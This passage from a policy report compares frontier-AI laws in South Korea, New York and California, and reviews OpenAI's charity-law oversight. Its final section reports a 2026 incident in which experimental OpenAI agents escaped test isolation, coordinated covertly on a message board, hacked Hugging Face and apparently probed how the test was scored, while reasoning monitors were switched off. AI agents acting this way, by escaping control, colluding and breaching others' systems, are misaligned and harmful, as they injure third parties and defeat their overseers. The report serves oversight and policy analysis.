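This is about one-seventh of the Korean threshold but above the EU's. If a team used its whole allocation on one model and released it in Europe, EU law could require it to assess severe risks even though Korean law did not. Conglomerates can add their own chips, so LG or SK Telecom could reach the Korean threshold sooner than Upstage.

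The penalties are also small. The ministry can investigate a developer and order it to stop or correct a violation. A developer that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about $22,000), and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The chips a team receives for one round cost over a thousand times the maximum fine. The ministry therefore has far more power over these companies as a funder than as a regulator, as long as they want the chips.

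Some members of parliament consider the Act too weak. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) describes nine amendment bills from about six weeks in summer 2026. The sponsors of one bill argue that the Act lacks a proper system for managing high-risk models. They want the state to be able to designate and control models that threaten national security or public safety. This power could cover a dangerous model that fell below the compute threshold.

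Businesses, by contrast, want looser rules. The Federation of Korean Industries has asked for 19 changes and complains that AI used only within a company faces the same rules as a service for customers (박, 2026, *사내용 AI까지 규제?*). Exempting such AI would make sense for an office tool that summarises meetings, but for a frontier model it would leave the same gap as China's exemption for models that are not offered to the public.

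The Act does not cover national defence and security. On 6 November the government's AI strategy committee decided to amend existing laws before writing new ones, but to prepare separate legislation for defence (김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). This gap already matters to the competition, because SK Telecom supplied one of its models for defence use and earned credit for it in the second round.

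### Why a company might refuse the money

The ministry's threat to withdraw support works best on companies that have few other sources of chips. Upstage would find 40 billion won of computing hard to replace. SK Telecom has annual revenue of roughly 17 trillion won and rents chips to others, so it could more easily leave if it disliked a safety condition. Naver's decision not to return suggests that a large company can manage without the project.

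Conglomerates have reasons besides the chips to stay in the competition. The official title helps with marketing, and a company that left over a safety test would have to explain why. Public contracts may eventually matter more. 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reports that an amendment to the AI Basic Act has required public bodies since July to consider AI products first when they buy. If they bought only models that had passed an outside safety test, the condition would also apply to companies that had never entered the competition.

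In October 2026, Parliament amended the Act to attach a condition to public money. Anyone who builds AI training data in a government project must share the data through a public platform, AI Hub (이 (2026), in *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화*). The rule depends on where the money comes from, so it applies to both companies and universities. Parliament could require safety tests in the same way, and companies would have less chance to negotiate the details than they do with the ministry.

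The harder problem is that the ministry enforcing the AI Basic Act also promotes Korean AI and funds the competition, so it wants the teams to succeed. Its 2027 budget plan gave over 6 trillion won to AI performance and infrastructure and less than 30 billion won to safety and trust, a ratio of 224 to 1, according to *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026). Chips cost much more than safety researchers, so the ratio exaggerates the difference in priorities. But the safety and trust budget is still less than the ministry spends on renting one team's chips for six months.

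### From grants to shares

By August the ministry had begun to doubt that the competition could produce a frontier model. Motif scored 47 points on the Artificial Analysis index, while Anthropic's Claude Opus scored 63. Ryu told reporters that since Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, companies and experts had agreed that the race now required investment on a different scale.

The competition will continue in the meantime. Its third round runs until the end of January 2027, and the ministry plans to choose the final two teams in mid-February and support them for the rest of the year. But officials have become less comfortable with eliminating companies. Ryu said the process had stigmatized the losers, and the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, wants to focus less on whom to drop and more on helping more developers grow (서 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 "독파모 계속된다…프론티어 AI에도 도전"*). That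 may be good industrial policy, but it weakens the threat of elimination that made the independence rule effective.

The government also plans a frontier AI project much larger than the competition. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports a planned investment of 4.7 trillion won, of which 3.9 trillion would pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips and the rest for training data. Companies would have to match the investment. Ryu thinks equaling the leading American companies is unrealistic and hopes instead to come close to the best Chinese open models.

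Parliament approved the 2027 budget on 2 December, including 4.6 trillion won for a top-level Korean model (김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*). The ministry had planned to invite applications as soon as the budget passed and to choose the recipients as early as February (이 (2026), in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*). Companies outside the current competition can apply. The ministry was still considering whether to invest through a company set up for the purpose.

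The new money will buy shares, unlike the current support. Bae told parliament in October that the ministry had first considered giving the work to the competition's two winners. It switched to an open call and share purchases because giving one company ten times as many chips as before might look like favouritism. Buying shares should also let the public benefit from any profits.

A shareholder can ask for things that a grant-giver usually can't, such as a board seat or a veto over the release of a model. The ministry could write a safety veto into the investment agreement that lasts as long as the state keeps its shares. But the state would lose money if it used the veto, because a delayed model earns nothing until it is released. The state-owned Korea Development Bank will review the investment, but its review is financial (안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*).

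Concentrating the money in one company also makes a threat to withdraw it less credible. The ministry could drop Naver easily because it had other teams. If one company held most of the country's best chips, dropping it would mean abandoning the national project, and Bae has said that failure could seriously affect the whole economy.

Bae's answers to parliament show that outsiders may learn little about the project. *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"* (서, 2026) reports that the opposition lawmaker Park Jeong-ha asked for the documents behind the plan. Bae replied that the ministry had handed over all its formal records but had not taken minutes at some meetings. He would not release the draft budget because the finance authorities objected, although lawmakers could come and read it.

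The new project will probably trigger the AI Basic Act's safety duties. Even if the new chips were no faster than B200s, 10,000 of them could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about four months. The ministry would then be enforcing the Act, which has a maximum fine of 30 million won, against a company in which the state had invested trillions of won. The ministry would be in a much stronger position if it made outside safety tests a condition of the investment before choosing the recipients in February.

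## New York and California: which builders the frontier AI laws cover

New York's frontier AI law explicitly exempts universities, while California's otherwise very similar law does not, so comparing the two shows what such an exemption changes. South Korea's general AI law and China's filing rules treat a university like a company when both offer the same service, and the EU's research exclusion depends on a model's purpose. In New York, a university can avoid duties that would apply to a company with an identical model, which is direct evidence that legal duties can depend on the kind of builder. The exemption may make little practical difference for now, because both laws cover only models much larger than any that a university seems to have trained.

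### How New York came to follow California

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. According to Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to Raise the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025), the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and some cheaper models trained on a larger one. It also barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths.

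Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, but only after lawmakers agreed to change it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". California had meanwhile passed its own law, SB 53, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the amendments Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 closely follow it. The amendments also removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the only part of the Act that could have kept a dangerous model off the market. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

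### What developers owe

Both laws apply to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. That is about 15 times the compute of the first large Apertus model. At the Swiss Apertus team's rate, a university would need roughly 89 million GPU hours to reach the threshold, or two and a half years on the 4,096 chips the team used.

A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained, or started to train, such a model. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are those who control the developer, those it controls, and those under the same control.

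The amended Act (New York State Senate, 2026) and *SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) divide the duties as follows.

| Duty | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report when releasing a model | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Report critical safety incidents | All, within 72 hours | All, within 15 days |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | All | All |
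| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large only | Large only |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, usually every three months | Large only | Large only |
| File an ownership statement and help pay for the regulator | Large only | No such duty |
| Protect safety staff who report dangers | Not in the Act | All |

Every developer must publish a short transparency report giving its website and a means of contact, along with the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. None of this shows whether the model is dangerous. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators were involved.

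Catastrophic risk means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The harm must come from a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A large developer's safety framework must explain how it recognises such risks, what it does about them and how it protects unreleased weights, but the developer chooses its own limits. Since the state can penalise a developer for breaking its framework, a cautious lawyer might advise keeping the promises vague.

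The duty to report incidents is also limited. A developer has to report the theft of a frontier model's weights only if it leads to death, injury or a catastrophe. One kind of incident must be reported even if no one has been hurt: a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, so the public will see only anonymised totals, from 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

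New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, while California's can seek up to $1 million for any violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. These penalties apply only to large developers, and the RAISE Act gives private citizens no right to sue over a violation.

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current ownership statement, which makes the statement the closest thing in either law to a licence. But the Act gives the state no grounds to refuse a developer whose statement is complete and true, and the penalty for not filing is only $1,000 a day. A privately held company must name everyone with a stake of 5% or more, while a publicly traded one must name only those with 50% or more. Even the 5% threshold would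 exclude at least fifteen of the eighteen government bodies that WireScreen found among Moonshot's backers.

New York has begun hiring staff to administer its frontier AI law. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported in September that the governor said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch". The state's AI oversight office, part of the Department of Financial Services, opened its registration portal on 10 November. A week later the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The oversight office can write rules and may consider requiring further reports, so builders' duties could grow without a new law.

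### Who is exempt in New York

The Act exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York "to the extent" that they do academic research on AI models, but it doesn't define academic research. Training a model to study how it learns would surely qualify, and selling access to it would not. Releasing the weights under a licence that allows commercial use, as the Apertus team did, is harder to classify, because publication is a normal part of research but also makes the model available to businesses.

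The exemption applies to the university and does not mention its partners, so a company that trained a model jointly with Columbia University would still have its own duties. The Act's definition of a person includes a "group of persons acting in concert", so the oversight office might treat the whole project as one developer.

The second exemption is for Empire AI, a computing project that New York set up in 2024. Central New York Business Journal's *New state budget includes funding for the Empire AI consortium* put the state's investment at $275 million and listed seven founding institutions, including Cornell, Columbia and the state and city university systems. Under the New York State Senate's *New York state empire artificial intelligence research program* (2024), a non-profit corporation manages the project, and the state owns the computing centre, which is at the University at Buffalo.

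Empire AI's exemption is broader than the universities' because it has no "to the extent" clause. The consortium could train a frontier model for a commercial purpose and have no obligations under the Act. Another law requires the state's development corporation to publish a yearly report on the institute from May 2027 (Counsel Stack's *Empire AI consortium reports* (2026)). The report must list the institute's private and academic partners and the number of small businesses that use its computers. It is mainly a check on how the project spends public money, and its required topics do not include dangerous capabilities.

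#### Government bodies

A laboratory that a government runs with its own employees also seems to fall entirely outside the Act. Only a "person" can be a frontier developer, and the definition of that term lists entities such as individuals, companies and associations before ending with "any other nongovernmental organization". The word "other" implies that everything on the list is nongovernmental.

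On this reading, a public university could have more freedom than a private one. Columbia is private, so it is exempt only for research. The State University of New York is part of the state government and might have no duties under the law even if it sold access to a model. The law's university exemption does not rule out this reading, because private universities would need it even if public ones were already outside the law. The oversight office could settle much of the doubt with a rule.

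State laboratories are more complicated still. The US Department of Energy owns Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, but a limited liability company runs it. The Act's definition of a person includes such companies, so the contractor appears to count as one. However, the US Constitution limits how far a state can regulate a contractor's work for the federal government, and the Act does not count lawful federal activity as a catastrophic risk.

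### What California does differently

Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) says California has "no broad explicit university exemption". SB 53 has no exemption for any type of institution, so a private university such as Stanford would have the same duties as a company if it trained a large enough model.

Public universities are a harder case, because the chapter of California law that contains these duties never defines "person", although other chapters of the same code do, including the one on building contractors. California courts have often been reluctant to read the word as covering government. In *Wells v. One2One Learning Foundation* (2006), the state's Supreme Court held that public school districts were not "persons" who could be sued under California's False Claims Act, but that the non-profit corporations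 running charter schools were. The University of California could make a similar argument, and it also has unusual independence under the state constitution. However, courts must interpret SB 53 liberally, and the law's purpose is to warn the public about dangerous models, whoever builds them.

SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a frontier developer and the federal government. This exception could help the national laboratories in California.

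California's most useful addition is its protection for whistleblowers. A frontier developer of any size may not stop employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents from reporting a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with authority over them, or punish them for doing so. Employees can sue, and once they show that the report contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with their directors every quarter.

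This is the only duty in either law that someone can clearly enforce against a small frontier developer. It would fit a university less well, because students on fellowships and visiting researchers may do much of the work without being employees.

### Five builders with the same model

The table covers five hypothetical builders, each of which trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and releases it to users in both states. "Basic duties" means the transparency report, incident reports and truthful statements. "All duties" means these plus everything else a large developer owes.

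| Builder | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| A New York university doing research | None | All duties if private with revenue above $500 million; uncertain if public |
| Empire AI | None | Probably basic duties and staff protection |
| A spin-out with $20 million in revenue | Basic duties | Basic duties and staff protection |
| A low-revenue laboratory that a conglomerate owns | All duties | All duties |
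| A foreign public university | Probably none | Uncertain |

Large research universities easily pass the revenue threshold, since neither law limits gross revenue to income from AI. Columbia, for example, takes in several billion dollars a year from tuition, grants and medical care. It could release a research model without any duties under New York's Act, but California could require a full safety framework if the model was available to Californians. Unlike New York's Act, SB 53 has no section on where a model must be developed or used, so a court would have to decide how far the California law reaches.

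Empire AI is a non-profit corporation, so it probably counts as a "person" under California's law. Its own revenue may well stay below $500 million. But if one of its founding universities controlled it, that university's revenue would count too.

Neither law sets a penalty for small developers that fail to publish a report, so the spin-out has legal duties but faces little risk if it ignores them. The states might use older laws instead. New York's attorney general can ask a court to stop a business from repeatedly acting illegally, and California's Unfair Competition Law lets officials act against unlawful business practices. A court might refuse to apply these laws this way, on the grounds that both legislatures chose to penalise only large developers.

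A company with $20 million in revenue could plausibly train such a model with investors' money. At the price South Korea's ministry pays for its teams' chips, about $30 million for 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, reaching the threshold would cost about

(10²⁶ ÷ (1.4 × 10²⁵)) × $30 million ≈ $210 million

Venture capitalists have put far more than this into AI startups with hardly any sales, so revenue is a poor measure of what a developer can afford. This spin-out would have counted as a large developer under New York's original test of $100 million in computing costs.

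The conglomerate's laboratory may have no more revenue than the spin-out, but all of the laws' duties apply to it because its parent's revenue counts. This rule is sensible because a group could otherwise avoid the law by moving its AI work into a subsidiary with no sales. The result is less clear when a conglomerate holds, say, 30% of a startup, because neither law defines control. A spin-out could also count as a large developer if its university controlled it, though universities often keep only small stakes, as Tsinghua did in Zhipu.

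New York's university exemption covers only institutions in the state, so a foreign public university would instead have to argue that it is not "nongovernmental", the word used in the law. The state could reply that a body like MBZUAI, which has its own legal personality, is closer to a corporation than to a government department. Even if that reply succeeded, federal law generally protects foreign states and their agencies from lawsuits in American courts, except over commercial activity. The attorney general might have to show that giving away a model was commercial. The university would face similar questions in California, but could not rely on the word "nongovernmental" there.

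#### Passing a model from campus to company

Both laws leave a gap when one company acquires a frontier model from another. According to Granted AI, the earlier version of the RAISE Act required a company that acquired full rights to a frontier model to take on the original developer's duties. Neither the amended text nor SB 53 has such a clause. Under both laws, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train the model.

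A New York university could therefore train a model as academic research and later sell it to a spin-out. The spin-out would not have trained the model, and a little fine-tuning would not bring its own computing above the threshold. On a literal reading, neither would have any obligations under New York's law. If the university had planned the sale from the start, the attorney general could argue that the training was never academic research, but such a plan can be hard to prove. Restoring the earlier clause would close the gap.

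### Should universities be exempt?

The best argument for the exemption is that compliance costs money and university models currently pose little risk. Few universities have staff who could write a safety framework or send the state a risk summary every three months. Morgan Lewis suggested in 2025 that startups and research organisations were less likely to cause critical harm. In SB 53's findings, the California legislature likewise said it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

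An opinion article in amNewYork, *AI Research and Investment Face Regulatory Headwinds if RAISE Act Becomes Law*, also warned that the original bill could disrupt the way universities work with companies. The Verge's *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* reports that New York University and Cornell belonged to a group of technology companies and universities that called the bill "unworkable" and ran advertisements against it. The bill already exempted academic research at the time. Membership doesn't prove that either university approved of the campaign, but universities with corporate partners are not entirely neutral on this question.

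The compute threshold addresses most of the concern about cost. A law that starts at 10²⁶ operations already leaves out ordinary academic work, so the exemption only helps a university that has trained one of the largest models in the world. A project that can spend some $210 million on computing can also afford to write a safety framework. If it can't, lawmakers could hold universities to only the basic duties, which would take a few hours for a team that already publishes a model card.

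The argument about risk has a similar weakness, because university models are relatively safe due to their small size, and a model above the threshold would be large. Someone who wants help making a pathogen gains as much from a university's model as from a company's, and possibly more if the university publishes the weights. California's legislature noted that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future and require further legislation.

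An exemption also gives companies a reason to move work to universities. New York limits this by exempting only academic research, but a company could still pay a university to do the most dangerous part of a project as research and then use the results. California's approach avoids this problem but has not been seriously tested, because no university seems to have trained a model large enough to show how burdensome the duties are.

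By 1 January 2027 the California Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update California's definitions. Under the law, its advice should aim the "large" category at "well-resourced" developers, which would be a good reason to consider a developer's funding or computing budget as well as its revenue. The department must also consider whether outsiders can verify which developers are covered. Outsiders can look up a listed company's revenue much more easily than they can estimate its training compute.

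### CalCompute

SB 53 also provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that California would place within the University of California if possible. A consortium of 14 academics, union representatives, public-interest advocates and technical experts was to design it. But this part takes effect only if the state provides money, and StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026) reports that the state budget left CalCompute out.

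An independent group that had been working with the state's Government Operations Agency then formed its own consortium, with the agency's approval. It includes researchers from seven Californian universities and plans to report by 1 January. Its report could be useful, but the group lacks the legal standing that the official consortium would have had.

In a report of 16 November, the agency recommended a more ambitious use for the CalCompute cluster. Independent researchers would use it to test advanced models and check developers' safety measures. A surcharge on the fees that developers pay to independent verification organisations would help fund it. The plan would make outside testers less dependent on companies, at least for models whose weights they can run.

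SB 53 also calls for recommendations on who may use the cluster and how the state should choose projects, so California could attach a safety condition to the computing time. New York could do the same with Empire AI, on which the state's own Act imposes no requirements.

Universities may set up their own AI data centers without waiting for the state. KQED's *Why California’s Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the state's community colleges have asked for $21 million to develop a more independent AI network, and that the University of California is considering something similar. The $21 million is about a tenth of the estimated cost of one training run at SB 53's threshold, so these projects are very unlikely to bring a university under the law soon.

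### Whether federal law will override the states

President Trump signed an executive order against burdensome state AI laws eight days before Hochul signed the original RAISE Act (Alston & Bird). The order created a task force to challenge state laws in court, including those that "unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce" (Global Relay), and required federal agencies to prepare recommendations for legislation that would override some state laws.

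The order does not cancel either state's law. Only Congress, a federal agency using powers that Congress has given it, or a court can do that, and Congress had passed no general override by early December 2026. New York opened its registration portal as planned. Both states have tried to reduce conflict with the federal government by allowing developers to meet the incident-reporting duty through an equivalent federal rule, if the state approves one. New York's Act applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, which should help New York defend it against the claim that it regulates commerce elsewhere.

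If Congress overrode the two laws, companies would no longer have most of the duties described here, but little would change for New York's universities. The states would probably keep their power as funders. A federal ban on regulating AI developers would not necessarily stop New York from deciding who may use a computing centre it owns, or on what terms.

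## OpenAI: charity law, lawsuits and a security incident

California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 under consumer-protection and nuisance laws much older than SB 53. He also has a power over OpenAI that he lacks over an ordinary startup, because a nonprofit controls the company and states supervise charities. Both kinds of law faced a hard case in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked another company. OpenAI tightened its safeguards considerably afterwards, but outsiders compelled very little of the change.

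### Why charity law applies

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most valuable work) benefits all of humanity. The nonprofit later set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors.

A charity has no shareholders who can sue if its directors misuse its assets, so in Delaware the attorney general represents its beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means everyone. California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, even if they are incorporated elsewhere.

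In 2024 OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings then conducted a review that lasted over a year, hiring outside lawyers and financial advisers to help, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders urged California to act as well. Their petition, San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust*, argues that a charity's assets must stay dedicated to its purpose and that the attorney general has a duty to ensure this. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) complained of "serious misconceptions", but the company had already agreed to leave the nonprofit in control.

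Both states allowed a revised plan in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the company's directors.

The states had a strong bargaining position because OpenAI needed them not to object, and they used it to obtain promises about safety as well as money. During the review, the two attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about deaths linked to chatbots, which they called "unacceptable", according to the Washington Examiner's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI*. The final terms include a promise to keep reducing risks to teenagers.

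### The October 2025 terms

Delaware and California agreed to similar terms with OpenAI. The table is based on California's signed contract, the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Safety decisions | The company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits | The contract does not define a safety decision |
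| Releases | The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it | The state cannot halt a release itself |
| Independence | The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, and within a year one more nonprofit director must also serve only on the nonprofit's board | The other directors can sit on both |
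| Notice | The state gets 21 days' warning before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, a new mission, weaker rights to appoint directors or a move out of California | No warning of releases and no duty to report incidents |
| Meetings | Senior company staff are available to the attorney general every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year | The meetings are private |
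| Disputes | The San Francisco Superior Court decides | No fixed penalty |

Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. When OpenAI turned it into an independent oversight body in September 2024, the other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, points out that every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the company's board in September 2026. Most of the people who could stop a release were therefore also directors of the company that would profit from it. OpenAI had not named the second nonprofit-only director, who was due by late October.

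If OpenAI broke the agreement, California could ask the court to order it to comply. The attorney general also kept all his other legal rights, and his decision not to object depended on OpenAI having given him accurate information. If OpenAI had misled him, he could in theory challenge the whole restructuring. But a judge would hesitate to undo it after investors had put billions of dollars into the company, so the threat of a challenge is less credible than it was before the deal.

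OpenAI is reportedly planning a share listing for 2027 or earlier, which could test the agreement. The nonprofit's control depends on a special class of shares, and the nonprofit's board decides whether to give them up. California would have 21 days to review a change of control and go to court, but it has no veto. A coalition of advocacy groups has asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to revisit the agreement before any listing, according to the Economic Security Project.

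### Has anyone used these powers?

In May 2026, Kolter testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He said that the safety committee had formally requested two model delays and had caused others by asking for more data before its final review, and that nobody had resisted.

This partly answers Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. But Kolter gave no reasons for the delays and no dates, so they may have happened before 2026, or even before the agreement with the states. The public learned of them only because OpenAI's directors had to testify in a lawsuit about something else.

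The committee also has few resources. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the company. At the same trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a grant-making organisation.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 communicated on a message board, and around 700 joined the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. Agents also broke into some of OpenAI's own research systems.

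OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the test. Not For Private Gain gives the following dates, mostly from OpenAI's own disclosures:

- **12 May:** the agents had begun to use the message board. An OpenAI team noticed messages that month but did not understand their significance.
- **27 June:** staff traced suspicious activity to the hacking test but advised that stopping it "was not required".
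- **4 July:** the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI fixed it and resumed testing three days later.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced the break-in, which it had reported to the police. OpenAI had not yet realised that its models were responsible.
- **21 July:** OpenAI said publicly that they were.

OpenAI has systems that monitor its models' written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour, but it admitted that they had not been running on these tests.

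The damage was fairly limited. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets and no other customer-facing models or data, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). A model with the same access and a more destructive goal could have done much more damage.

These models were still experimental, so a power to halt releases could not have prevented the attack. The safety committee's remit also covers development, so it could have demanded better monitoring, but only if someone had told it about the warning signs. OpenAI has not said whether anyone did. OpenAI could also have raised the incidents at California's quarterly meetings, but the agreement did not require it to.

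### What OpenAI did next

OpenAI let outside researchers examine the attack. Two employees of METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at its offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own technical report. The researchers concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

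The researchers said that OpenAI had not redacted anything important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. That makes the report more credible than a company's account of itself. But OpenAI chose to let them in, and six days is short. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for investigators to have enough access to trace such behaviour to particular training runs, which could take weeks or months.

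OpenAI also paused some of its work twice. It announced the first pause on 18 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes this pause to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its main safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that another research model escaped from a restricted training environment on 20 September. OpenAI announced a second pause on 25 September and ended it on 1 October.

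During the second pause, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. Ideally, they would do this with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the risks are acceptable. Airlines and nuclear plants already use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls such rigour an "aspirational north star" because each more capable model can behave in new ways.

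By November OpenAI had firmer procedures. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, use by its own staff and public release, with a review before a model moves to the next stage. Frontier training now runs without internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically, and staff can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). These measures address what went wrong in July much more directly than a stricter release test would have.

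#### Voluntary and compelled

No outsider is known to have ordered the pauses, METR's visit, the technical report or the new reviews. The safety committee, which OpenAI said would oversee its investigation of the attack, may have demanded some of them, but OpenAI has not published any such demand. OpenAI could drop these measures unless the committee or a court objected.

OpenAI did act under pressure. Fifteen states demanded transparency, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Bonta had opened an investigation by early September, and OpenAI published its November safeguards two days after Bonta sued.

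California subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September. According to the state, OpenAI replied mostly with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages, but it also told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If California's figures are right, the state learned through its investigation of more than 50 incidents that OpenAI had not voluntarily disclosed.

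SB 53 may also have required OpenAI to report the attack to California confidentially. OpenAI's enforceable commitments under that law are narrower than its voluntary ones. In May 2026, it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and EU rules. Not For Private Gain notes that this document omits the Preparedness Framework's commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level, and mostly covers models released outside the company. The experimental agents that attacked Hugging Face had not been released and were not meant to leave OpenAI's systems.

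### How a liability claim works

Negligence is the most common basis for suing someone over an accident. In the United States, the injured person generally has to prove four things.

1. **Duty:** the defendant had a legal obligation to take care. People usually owe this to anyone they could foreseeably injure, but often not to someone who only loses money. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court held that businesses could not recover income they had lost because of a gas leak that had not damaged their property. Many victims of an AI cyberattack could face the same problem.
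2. **Breach:** the defendant was less careful than a reasonable person would have been.
3. **Causation:** the harm would not have happened without the breach, or the breach was a substantial factor in it, and the link is not too remote.
4. **Damage:** the claimant suffered an actual loss.

Judges sometimes explain breach with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless if it leaves out a precaution when

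cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm

Suppose monitoring a test costs $1 million and would remove a 2% chance of $100 million in damage. The expected harm is $2 million, so a careful developer would pay for the monitoring. The probability is hard to estimate for a new kind of model, but a developer that has already lost control of its agents dozens of times cannot reasonably treat the risk as remote.

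Hugging Face would have a fairly strong claim on breach and causation, since OpenAI has admitted that its models carried out the attack and that its monitors were not running. Most of the other 80 or so incidents would be harder to sue over, because a near miss causes no damage. Negligence law therefore gives a developer little direct reason to report near misses, even though they are the best warning of a later accident.

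Product liability in the United States, as under the EU's new directive, generally depends on a defect, such as a dangerous design or a missing warning, rather than on carelessness. In some Californian cases, once the claimant shows that the design caused the harm, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. American courts have not settled whether a chatbot counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims to proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's death.

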